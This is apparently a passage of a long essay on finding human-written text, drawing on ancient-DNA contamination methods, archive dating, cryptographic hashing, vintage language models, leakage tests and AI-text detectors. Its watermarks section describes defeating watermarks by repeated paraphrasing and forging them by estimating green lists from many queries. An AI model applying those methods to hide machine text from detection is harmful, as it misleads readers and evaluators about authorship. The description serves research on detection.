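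The damage is better for telling old DNA from new than for dating it. *Temporal patterns of damage and decay kinetics of DNA*, a study of pressed plants from museum collections, found the damage pattern in every historic specimen and in no modern one. Older specimens had more damage, but age accounted for only 45% of the variation among 71 plants, and for 27% when the oldest group was excluded. Climate also affects the damage. Fragment length is a weaker sign of age. *Temporal Patterns of Nucleotide Misincorporations and DNA Fragmentation in Ancient DNA* (Sawyer, Krause and colleagues, 2012) compared remains from 18 to 60,000 years old and found that fragments did not get consistently shorter over time.

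Software can use the damage to authenticate a sample as a whole by plotting how often C has become T at each distance from the fragment ends. *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* treats a rate of at least 10% at the ends as a sign of potentially authentic DNA. Such a rate shows that some of the DNA is old, but much of the rest may still be modern.

Software can also keep only the fragments that look damaged. PMDtools, one of the programs described in *Ancient mitochondrial DNA analysis of human remains*, gives each fragment a score based on its mismatches, the quality of the reading and normal genetic variation.

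Sorting fragments by damage loses genuine DNA, because many genuine fragments show no damage. If a fifth of the cytosines at fragment ends have decayed, and about one end position in five was originally a cytosine, then about 4% of genuine fragments show damage at a given end, and about 8% at one end or the other. A filter that checked only the last base at each end would therefore discard about 92% of the genuine DNA. Checking more bases keeps more genuine fragments, but also more modern ones that have a T for some other reason.

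Researchers working on a human finger or toe bone from Obłazowa Cave in Poland ran into this problem. *Boomerang and bones* reports 9,834 mitochondrial fragments and an estimated contamination of 74%. Once the team had restricted the analysis to damaged fragments, they had too few left to reconstruct the mitochondrial genome. In sediments from the Neanderthal site of El Salt in Spain, a strict filter kept an average of 6,836 bacterial sequences per sample, about 0.07% of the DNA, according to *Components of a Neanderthal gut microbiome recovered from fecal sediments*. Most of what it removed was probably recent, but nobody can say how much of it was old. (The team ran their blanks through the same filter, which is a good habit.)

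Filtering works well when enough DNA remains afterward. *Present-Day DNA Contamination in Ancient DNA Datasets* (Peyrégne and Prüfer, 2020) describes how researchers reconstructed the mitochondrial genome of a Neanderthal ancestor more than 400,000 years old from a highly contaminated sample. Several damaged fragments covered each position, so the reconstructed sequence would be correct as long as contaminants were a minority of those fragments at every position.

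Contaminating DNA can also decay. *Evidence of Authentic DNA from Danish Viking Age Skeletons* cites a 2006 study in which modern human DNA, after about ten years in storage, looked as damaged as ancient DNA. A damage filter could therefore keep DNA from an archaeologist who contaminated a bone a century ago.

### Estimating how much is modern

To estimate the percentage of contamination, researchers usually begin with mitochondrial DNA. A cell contains many copies of it, so more of it survives, and all the copies in one person are normally the same. Researchers look for diagnostic sites, which are positions where the ancient individual differs from nearly everyone alive today. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* mentions 130 of these sites for a Neanderthal from El Sidrón in Spain.

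Suppose 1,000 reads (sequenced fragments) each cover one diagnostic site, and 30 of them have the modern variant. The simplest estimate of contamination is 30/1,000, or 3%. But some of the 30 may be genuine fragments that the sequencing machine misread. If the chance of mistaking either variant for the other is *e*, and the observed share of modern variants is *m*, the corrected estimate is

*c* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

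With an error rate of 0.5%, this gives 0.025/0.99, or about 2.5%. Sampling variation matters more than the correction here, since the 95% interval for 30 out of 1,000 is about 2% to 4%.

Decay can also make a genuine fragment look modern if the ancient variant is C and the modern one is T. To avoid this, *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary* used only differences that this kind of damage doesn't produce, which left 11 of 123 sites.

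In some samples, contamination is far above 3%. *Schmutzi*, which presents a program for estimating contamination, reports counts for a Neanderthal from Mezmaiskaya in Russia. At 111 diagnostic sites, 1,989,785 bases matched present-day humans and 2,443,418 matched Neanderthals, so the contamination was 44.9%.

That figure is a share of bases, not of fragments. Peyrégne and Prüfer point out that the two shares differ when contaminating fragments are longer than genuine ones, as they often are. If 10 of 100 fragments are modern and twice as long as the others, they contain 20 of every 110 bases, or about 18%.

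Diagnostic sites are harder to find when the ancient individual belonged to a population much like our own. In such cases, the program contamMix compares each fragment with the sample's main sequence and with mitochondrial genomes from other people. *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* used 311 such genomes from around the world and treated a sample as contaminated if more than 5% of its fragments matched one of them better than the sample's main sequence.

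Low contamination in mitochondrial DNA doesn't guarantee low contamination in nuclear DNA, which makes up most of the genome, because different types of cells have different numbers of mitochondria. If the contaminating cells had half as many mitochondria per nucleus as the bone's own cells, 3% contamination in the mitochondrial DNA would mean about 6% in the nuclear DNA.

### The single X chromosome

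Researchers can check nuclear DNA from men directly for contamination. People have two copies of most chromosomes, so two variants at one position are normal. But a man usually has only one X chromosome, so all the fragments that cover a given position on it should agree, and any disagreement comes from error or contamination. To tell these apart, researchers compare positions known to vary between people with neighboring positions that don't vary, where any disagreement must be an error.

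Say that 1.0% of reads disagree with the majority at the variable positions and 0.4% at their neighbors. The extra 0.6% is due to contamination, but the total contamination is higher because the contaminating person will often have the same variant as the ancient man. If they differ at 30% of the variable positions, the contamination is about 0.6%/0.3, or 2%.

Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so contamination from a woman affects a male sample's X chromosome twice as much as its other chromosomes. Peyrégne and Prüfer therefore treat the contamination estimate from the X chromosome as an upper limit for the rest of the genome. For female remains, researchers can count fragments of the Y chromosome, which women normally lack, but this detects only contamination from men.

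Newer methods work for both sexes. *ContamLD*, by Nakatsuka, Harney and colleagues, relies on the tendency of neighboring variants to be inherited together. A second person's DNA breaks up the usual combinations, and the method estimates the amount of contamination from the extent of this disruption. Peyrégne and Peter's *AuthentiCT* (2020) models the damage along each fragment and estimates what share of fragments fit an undamaged source. It doesn't require knowing how the ancient person and the contaminating person are related, and 10,000 fragments can be enough. But it assumes that contaminants are undamaged, and it underestimated the contamination in one sample from a Denisovan (a member of another extinct human group), probably because the contaminant had decayed too.

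Researchers usually combine several methods because each has different weaknesses. *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary* gives three contamination estimates for one Neanderthal, with ranges of 9.5% to 11.5% from DNA damage, 9% to 11% from comparison with modern mitochondrial genomes, and 5.4% to 12.2% from diagnostic sites. Their agreement is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because the second calculation used the first as its starting point. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* uses five approaches, including *AuthentiCT*.

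Even a very low contamination estimate can be worthless if the data don't meet the method's assumptions. In 2022, a team published DNA from a skeleton about 14,000 years old from Red Deer Cave in China, and used *AuthentiCT* to estimate its contamination at 0.7% or less. The method relies on damage being similar at both ends of the DNA fragments. In *Concerns about ancient DNA data reported for Mengzi Ren* (2025), Tabin, Patterson and colleagues found the damage mostly at one end, along with many errors that decay doesn't cause. When they ran contamMix, only 55% to 66% of the mitochondrial DNA matched the main sequence. The original team had reported 94% to 100% after restricting the test to 14 hand-picked positions. The errors also make it hard to derive an exact contamination rate from the lower match rate, but the claim of 0.7% or less no longer has much support.

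Researchers can sometimes use a highly contaminated sample if they know roughly how contaminated it is. Peyrégne and Prüfer describe an analysis that showed how early and late Neanderthals were related, using samples with up to 65% contamination. Its calculations included the contamination, with no attempt to remove every modern fragment.

### When the reference is contaminated

All these comparisons rely on reference genomes, which can be contaminated too. GenBank is a public database that researchers use to identify DNA, and RefSeq is a more strictly selected collection. *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) reports 2,161,746 contaminated entries in GenBank (0.54%) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%). Human DNA was among the most common contaminants.

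The program Conterminator looks for nearly identical stretches of DNA in very different kinds of organism, such as an animal and a bacterium. It reports a match of at least 100 bases if one copy is on a short piece of assembled DNA and the other is on a long one, since contaminants usually end up on short pieces. It would miss human DNA in a chimpanzee genome, because both are animals, so the true number of contaminated entries is probably higher than it reports.

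Even the well-studied standard genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* contained about 4,200 bases from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Steinegger and Salzberg checked this stretch against raw data from the same strain of worm. Only six reads matched it, while the rest of the chromosome had about 100 reads at each position.

Errors like this can spread and look like independent evidence. DNA that matched the sheep genome had contaminated many bacterial samples, and automatic software translated it into a protein that probably doesn't exist. Databases then listed 185 almost identical versions of this protein from widely separated groups of bacteria, which might suggest that it was important and that evolution had preserved it.

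*Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* reports a later screen of GenBank, which marked 1.30% of sequences but only 0.16% of bases as suspect in April 2023. The two screens used different methods, so the rise from the earlier screen's 0.54% doesn't show that the database got worse. By the later method, the contaminated share had stayed about the same while GenBank grew.

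### What carries over to text

Text from before ChatGPT already serves as a blank for testing detectors, and evaluators can also run blanks through their own processing. For example, if they use a language model to correct scanning errors, the model may rewrite some of the prose. They can check for this by testing the model on pages whose exact wording they know. Neither blank detects generated text that was already on a page when evaluators collected the page, just as a laboratory blank doesn't detect DNA from the archaeologist who dug up the bone.

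Replication can also be used to check text, but it has the same weakness as it does for bones. A second team with its own sample and software can catch mistakes in collection or processing, but if it uses the same detector, it will tend to overlook the same generated texts. A different kind of evidence is more useful, such as records of who wrote the text and what tools they used. Such records are the text equivalent of the handling history that Gilbert wanted for the Cro-Magnon bones.

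Evaluators could also report a contamination rate with its margin of error and method, as ancient-DNA researchers do. Tabin and colleagues were able to challenge the 0.7% figure because the original team had named their program and published their sequences. If a corpus is described only as "filtered for AI text", critics have no rate or method to check. Evaluators should also state whether the rate counts documents or words, and correct it for the detector's errors.

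The damage test has no equivalent for text, because text doesn't decay with age. A sentence from 1890 and an exact copy typed this morning contain the same characters. Paper and ink age, but a digital copy of the words keeps no trace of that. A developer can watermark a model's output, but this marks new text instead of old, and unmarked text could still come from a model that doesn't add a watermark.

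Diagnostic sites don't transfer well either, because no word or phrase appears in all generated text and never in human writing. Majority rule can recover an ancient sequence when most of the damaged fragments at each position are genuine, but it is unreliable for web text. Generated articles are now so common on the web that an evaluator who assumed the most common style was human could keep the wrong texts.

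## The case for dated archives

An archive date removes the need to judge style. If Common Crawl copied a page in 2014, no chatbot wrote it, however flat or repetitive the prose. Unlike a detector, an archive date doesn't become less reliable when new models come out.

The argument assumes that the text existed by a certain date and that models had written hardly any text of that kind by then. If both premises are true, a corpus sampled fairly from that period contains about the same share of generated text as everything published at the time, which for most of the history of writing is zero. Archives provide evidence for the first premise, and the history of language models provides it for the second.

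### A catalogue of old sources

John Graham-Cumming, a British software engineer and former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, keeps a list of such sources on his website, Low-background Steel. The Register (2025) reports that he registered the domain in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, he said the aim was to keep track of "stuff that we know humans made."

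Palmer, in *We used to hoard pre-nuclear steel*, names five entries:

- a full copy of Wikipedia from August 2022
- Project Gutenberg's collection of public-domain books
- the Library of Congress photo archives
- the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of GitHub projects from February 2, 2020
- wordfreq, a tool that gives word frequencies in many languages

Robyn Speer, the developer of wordfreq, ended the project in September 2024 because the web had filled with "slop generated by large language models, written by no one to communicate nothing."

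The Wikipedia copy and the code vault are fixed, so all the text in them existed by their dates. Project Gutenberg still adds books, and a volunteer preparing one today could use a language model to correct the scan or write a note. An evaluator who wants to rule this out needs an old copy of the collection. The wordfreq dataset contains word counts rather than passages, so it can supply a baseline for vocabulary but no test items.

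### How to establish a date

The date printed on a web page is the weakest evidence of a text's age, because the page's owner can change it. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues make this point about date stamps in general in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*. They consider data *collected* before 2022 almost certainly free of generated text.

An archive capture is much better evidence, because an outside organization copied the text and recorded when. The text was written no later than the capture date, and may be far older. Captures are plentiful, with more than a trillion pages indexed by the Internet Archive alone, according to Swan's *Epochs of contamination*. The evaluator has to take the text from the archived copy, because the live page may have changed since.

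Libraries do the same job for print. In many countries publishers must deposit a copy of each book with a national library, which logs its arrival, and it's hard to alter a book on a shelf without leaving traces. But most evaluators work from a scan and a catalogue entry, and the date in the entry may not be the date of the scanned text. This is a serious problem for vintage models.

### What a hash proves

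A cryptographic hash can date a text without anyone publishing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The holder of a text computes its hash.
2. The holder sends the hash, without the text, to several unconnected parties, such as a timestamping service and a newspaper. Each records or prints it with the date.
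3. Years later, the holder shows the text to a checker.
4. The checker computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded ones.

If the hashes match, either the text existed on the recorded day or somebody later constructed a text to fit the recorded hash. With no known shortcut, constructing one would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, or 10⁷⁷. At a trillion billion guesses per second, that is roughly 10⁴⁸ years, so the text existed on the recorded day.

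None of these steps tests who wrote the text. The hash is computed only from the characters in the file, so an essay by a language model can be hashed and dated just like one by a person. If a student had GPT-3 write an essay in 2021 and lodged its hash with three services, the hash would prove the date, but the essay would still be generated text. Inferring human authorship from the date also requires the premise that models wrote little text of this kind at the time. That premise is false for 2026, so a hash lodged then is not evidence of human authorship.

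Nobody can hash a text retroactively. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion wished that people had timestamped all the data available around 2015. A hash made today of the August 2022 Wikipedia copy can only reveal changes made after today. For the years in between, evaluators have to trust whoever stored the file. The hash is still worth making because archives are vulnerable. Swan mentions a major cyberattack on the Internet Archive in 2024.

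One hash can cover a whole archive. The archivist hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. A million documents take 20 rounds. To prove later that one document was in the archive, the archivist needs only that document and 20 other hashes, one from each round, which is little enough data for any library to handle.

The number of independent sources for a date matters more than the number of records, because twenty captures by one archive can all be wrong for the same reason. If three organizations each had a 1% chance of recording a false date, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million, but only if their errors were independent.

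### A worked record

Dendro is a small project that applies this reasoning to individual texts. Its dataset, dendro-lowbackground, dates from August 2026 and contains 5,034 titles and abstracts from arXiv, a public server for research papers. It gives each one an existence bound and an estimated probability of human origin, which the software assigns without analyzing the prose.

One record is for a physics abstract about quantum annealers, a type of quantum computer:

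| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Existence bound | June 6, 2017 |
| Assumed share of generated text at that date | about 0.4% |
| Organizations vouching for the date | 1 (arXiv) |
| Strength of the evidence for the date (log-odds) | 6.5 |
| Probability of human origin | 99.5% |
| 90% interval for that probability | 85.2% to 99.7% |

A rough calculation shows where the 99.5% comes from. If the log-odds are natural logarithms, the odds that the date is sound are about 667 to 1, which leaves a 0.15% chance that it isn't. If the date is sound, the chance that a model wrote the abstract is 0.4%. If it isn't, suppose the chance is 50%. The overall chance is then

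0.9985 × 0.4% + 0.0015 × 50% ≈ 0.47%

The record implies 0.48%. (Dendro's exact formula may differ.)

Most of the doubt therefore comes from the 0.4%, which is a point on an assumed prevalence curve. It's probably too high, because it implies that machines wrote one in 250 abstracts in 2017, two years before OpenAI announced GPT-2. If the curve is set to zero for that year, the same calculation gives less than 0.1%.

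The interval is wide because only one organization vouches for the date. The record is flagged because compromising arXiv would be enough to change that date. According to the dataset's notes, the lower end of the interval would be comfortably above 95% for a document that the Internet Archive and Common Crawl had also recorded. The project counts a text as "low-background" if it existed before 2021 and the lower end is at least 80%, a threshold that admits 2,500 records but would admit none if raised to 90%.

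The dataset also shows how easily a text can be given the date of a different version. The notes describe the date as that of first submission, yet several papers with 2017 identifiers have bounds in late February 2019, which look like the dates of later revisions. The later date is safer as an existence bound, because authors can rewrite an abstract when they revise a paper, and the first submission shows only that the original wording existed.

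### Vintage models as a test

Anyone who trains a vintage model relies on the recorded dates of texts totaling billions of words, and can use the finished model to check them. If the model can describe an event from after its cutoff in detail it couldn't have guessed, later text got into the training set.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, the US public domain cutoff. Asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Roosevelt's name could be a guess, since he was already a well-known politician in 1930, but the National Recovery Act of 1933 could not. Talkie also had some information about the Second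 World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The researchers had tried to prevent this with a filter that rejected documents based on short word sequences that didn't belong in text from before 1931. They call the result imperfect and are working on better classifiers.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters, was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, yet it correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918. An earlier version correctly dated the Civil Rights Act to 1964.

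### How later text gets in

Luo and colleagues traced both answers to probable sources. Almost 98% of their corpus comes from Harvard Library's digitized books, which they had filtered by the main date in the catalogue. For a single book this is the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it can be the year the series began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that describes Czechoslovakia passed the filter because the series started in 1882, and a House of Representatives journal that mentions the Civil Rights Act passed because that series started in 1789.

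*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) also shows that catalogue dates can be unreliable. It describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from Polish libraries through the Internet Archive. Kocur checked 3,978 documents from outside those libraries and found 13 scans from lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and 27 user uploads with no statement about rights. The date field did not reveal a problem with any of these 40 documents.

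Even a correct date may not apply to all the text in a book. A modern edition of an old book can have a new introduction or footnotes. A translation can be a century later than the original. Kocur's corpus still contains 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, because the online library that supplied them had classified the works by literary period.

Scanned pages can also contain text added later, such as stamped library names and the notices and web addresses that digitization services insert. Luo and colleagues mention that TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produces the phrase "Digitized by Google."

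An old page can also have a new transcription, because a scan is only an image and software has to turn it into text. Levine and colleagues found that recent models that read images transcribe more accurately than older software but sometimes insert modern facts. The text in effect has two dates, one for the printed page and one for the transcript, and the evaluator can safely assume only that the text in the file existed by the later date.

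That leaves a hard choice, because the older software makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues trained models on conventional machine transcripts and on human transcripts of the same texts. For the same amount of computation, training on the machine transcripts gave only 30% of the performance of training on the human ones. Simple rules for cleaning up the text raised this to about 70%, but such rules can't repair everything. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and gave up on nine, mostly because the software had shuffled columns or lost parts of sentences. A language model asked to restore such a passage would have to invent some of it.

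Finally, later language can enter a model after its main training. Developers usually turn a model into a chatbot by training it on example conversations, and the easiest way to get these is from a modern chatbot. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to grade answers and hold practice conversations. After the grading stage, an earlier version of Talkie wrote its answers as listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this." Claude wrote the first thousand questions, people checked them, and TypewriterLM learned from them to write the rest.

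### What the filters catch

Kocur's filter is the best documented of the three. It looks for words that date a text, such as "hitler" and "gestapo," for publishers' notices, and for phrases containing later years. Some words that seem to date a text are unreliable, since "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914 and "telefon" appears in 72,719 documents. Years are even less reliable. A scanned encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the software had misread 1289, and a genuine text from 1908 mentions 1968 because a loan would be paid off that year. Kocur therefore never rejected a document for its years alone. If a document had two later years, the filter also required at least 80% of certain word forms to have the modern spelling before rejecting it on that basis. If it had three or more, the filter required at least 20%.

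The filters and other checks removed 3,733 of 298,102 documents, though 418 of those removed were duplicates rather than suspected later text. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero. This shows that the software worked, but not how much other later text it missed, because the filter removes every document containing that word.

Better evidence comes from checks that the filter didn't use. Kocur read documents that had narrowly passed and found one real leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in 1920. After training the models, Kocur went through the online library's records for the 2,714 documents from that source. Ninety were certainly too late, and they make up 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%. This range is useful for one source but doesn't cover the scans, which make up over 99% of the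 corpus. A later text among the scans would pass if it avoided modern words and dates.

### TypewriterLM's event test

Luo and colleagues built a test from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. First they measured how surprising a model finds the description of each event. A language model assigns a probability to every token, and an improbable text gets a high score:

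surprise in bits per byte = −ln(probability of the text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. Scores for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the same period. So most of the later events were new to TypewriterLM, though an average over hundreds of events can't rule out a few leaks.

They then asked the models directly whether they knew each event and when it happened. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite selected 1,744 questions that it could answer itself, and graded the answers. A strict pass required the right year and a correct fact beyond the wording of the question. A relaxed pass required only the fact. Here are the results for five vintage models, using the versions trained to answer questions where the researchers tested one:

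| Model | Cutoff | Known events before cutoff (strict / relaxed) | Known events after cutoff (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Low leakage figures in the last column mean little for a model that can't recall the events it should know. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage, but it also failed every question about its own period under the strict rule. TypewriterLM passed on seven of 1,168 later events under the relaxed rule. If it recalls about a fifth of the events in its training text, those seven suggest that the text contains about 35 of the later events, or 3% of those tested. The true number could be higher, since an event mentioned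 on one misdated page is harder to recall than one described in hundreds of books. It could also be lower if some of the seven answers were guesses.

The test is also limited to events that Gemini has learned about, and it can't detect attitudes or turns of phrase from after 1913. Larger models will probably leak more visibly, because they memorize more of their training data.

### Do these leaks undermine the case?

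The leaks are a problem for anyone who wants a model with no knowledge of the future, but they matter much less to an evaluator who wants human writing. A House journal from the 1960s doesn't belong in a corpus that ends in 1913, but people wrote it. For the evaluator, the important date is when the scan and transcript were made. If both existed by 2015, every word is from 2015 or earlier, including any library stamps or newly added introduction.

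In the cases that researchers traced, a catalogue date had been applied to text it didn't describe. Nobody found a capture containing text written after the capture date. Models with recent cutoffs can be trained on text that software dated at publication. Kocur describes two examples. TiMaGPT is a series of 12 models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on old versions of Wikipedia articles and dated news, and ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Talkie and Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, have to rely on historical documents instead. Dating text is easier for evaluators who collect web text from before ChatGPT, provided they use capture dates.

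### Using vintage models to avoid leakage

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction." Talkie's knowledge of the United Nations shows that this is too strong, but it's close enough for some tests. They tested vintage models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, a language from the 1990s. They gave each model a few example programs and 100 tries per problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A misdated computing manual would have helped with these problems and a stray page about Roosevelt wouldn't have, so evaluators should look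 for leaks relevant to their test.

To see how much the old text limits Talkie's performance, the researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that poor transcription and differences in subject matter explain the rest of the gap. Benchmark leakage into the twin's training set could also contribute, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

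### Machine-made text from before ChatGPT

The second premise, that models wrote hardly any text before a chosen date, is safe for 1913 but less so for 2022. John Clark built a machine that produced Latin verse in the 1830s and 1840s, and Christopher Strachey programmed a computer to write love letters in 1952. Early examples like these are too rare to affect a corpus, but free machine translation and automatically generated spam were common on the web long before ChatGPT.

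Whether machine translations and program-generated spam count as contamination depends on the purpose. A machine-translated article has a person's ideas in a machine's wording, so it's a poor sample of how people write. Spam programs that fill in templates or swap synonyms are not language models, but their output is no better as a human baseline. Detectors built to recognize chatbot prose may miss both, so a low rate of flagged pages in an old crawl doesn't show that either was rare. *What's In My Big Data* analyzes ten training sets, including two older than ChatGPT (C4 and The Pile), and lists synthetic and low-quality text among its common findings.

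Early language models add a little more machine-written text. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and gave some outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The Arctic Code Vault was made after GPT-2's release, and the August 2022 Wikipedia copy was made after both. The amounts were probably small. The Pew study and He and Govindan flagged only 1% to 2% of pages or sites from around that time, and some of those were probably false positives.

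A share of 1% hardly matters for comparing styles, but it matters a lot for measuring a detector's false-positive rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, but 0.5% of the supposedly human texts are generated and the detector catches 90% of those. It will flag

0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 90% ≈ 0.55%

of the collection, and the evaluator will report a false-positive rate more than five times too high. An earlier date avoids most of this error, which is a good reason to prefer pages from 2014, as He and Govindan did, to pages from 2022. It doesn't remove older machine translation or spam. For those, an evaluator has to choose sources with known editors, such as newspapers or parliamentary records.

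### Old archives are already training data

An old date does not prevent benchmark leakage, because developers train models on the same archives. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, collected for training language models. The Decoder lists Project Gutenberg, Library of Congress books, arXiv papers and British parliamentary debates among its sources. Project Gutenberg is also in Graham-Cumming's catalogue, and arXiv is the only source for dendro-lowbackground.

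A passage from these archives is suspect as a test item for a current model. Hiding the questions doesn't help if the model has memorized a passage that contains the answers. Asking a new question about an old text helps more, but the model may still know the text better than a human reader would.

Private text from before 2022 would meet both needs if it stayed private. Burden and colleagues point out that email and messaging services, spelling and grammar checkers, and storage platforms hold a great deal of it. They suggest that a trusted body could hold such data and charge for access. They have AI training in mind, however, and training on the data would end its use for tests. Privacy is one obstacle. Another is that some of the companies that hold this text also develop language models, so even unpublished text may have reached the models that an evaluator wants to test.

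## The case for detecting generated text

An archive from before ChatGPT contains nothing about this year's elections, software or slang, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model writes the way people write in 2026 needs text from 2026. Much of the web text from that year is generated. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that some readers can identify generated text accurately, but nobody can hire enough of them to read ten million pages, so cleaning present-day text on that scale requires a detector.

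The case also depends on detectors being accurate, and in 2023 many were not. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, that figure fell to 11.6%. The best detectors of 2026 rarely flag human writing.

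### How detectors work

Likelihood-based detectors rely on the tendency of language models to choose words that language models consider probable. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to token *i* given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

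Perplexity alone is a poor guide, because a model given an odd prompt writes odd text and people often write predictably. Binoculars corrects for the first problem by dividing the perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are under another model. DetectGPT makes many small changes to the text and checks whether they lower its probability, as they tend to when a model wrote the original. These methods need no training examples, but *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) notes that they work best with access to the model that wrote the text.

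Pangram's detectors are trained classifiers, neural networks that learn from labeled examples of human and generated text. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) credit much of the low false-positive rate to training that concentrates on the classifier's mistakes. The company searches large collections of human writing for texts that the classifier wrongly flags as generated. For each one, a language model writes a counterpart on the same subject and of similar length, and both go into the next round of training, so the classifier can't use subject or length to tell them apart.

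The newest method is to give a general-purpose model one text and ask it for observations, supporting quotations and an estimate of how much of the prose is machine-written. Older models did this badly, but accuracy has improved. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 averaged 55% accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose, GPT-5.2 from 2025 averaged 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026 averaged 94%.

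### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In one common design, a secret rule uses each token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list for the next token, and the model favors green. Anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. A text with 140 green tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. The test works regardless of the writer's style, so it should not be especially likely to flag learners of English or people who write manuals.

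The main weakness of watermarks for cleaning a corpus is that they mark only text from developers who use them. If the developers behind 60% of the generated text on the web used watermarks, a detector that caught all of that text would still miss the other 40%. Rewriting also removes the watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues had a second model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times, and the share detected fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

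Researchers could also forge a watermark. They queried a small watermarked model a million times and estimated the green lists for 181 common words, which is enough to help a person write text that the detector flags. A developer can instead store every output and search the store for matches, but this has the same problem. Someone can have the model paraphrase a human text, and the original then matches the stored paraphrase. Storing outputs also requires the developer to keep users' conversations.

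### How accurate they are

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages and versions of them generated by four models. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, never scored below 0.9979 for any combination of model and genre. The free detector, a classifier trained on GPT-2 output, scored between 0.40 and 0.78. BFI's summary of the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), gives the free detector's worst false-positive rate as 78%.

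The largest recent test is by Desai and colleagues, who used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages. They distinguished between a document's ideas and its prose, because a person may come up with an argument and have a model write it up. The table shows how often detectors correctly identified who wrote the prose. ProseLens is a trained classifier from the University of Maryland, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a general-purpose model with downloadable weights.

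| Detector | Fully human | Fully generated | Human ideas, machine prose | False positives on trusted English texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
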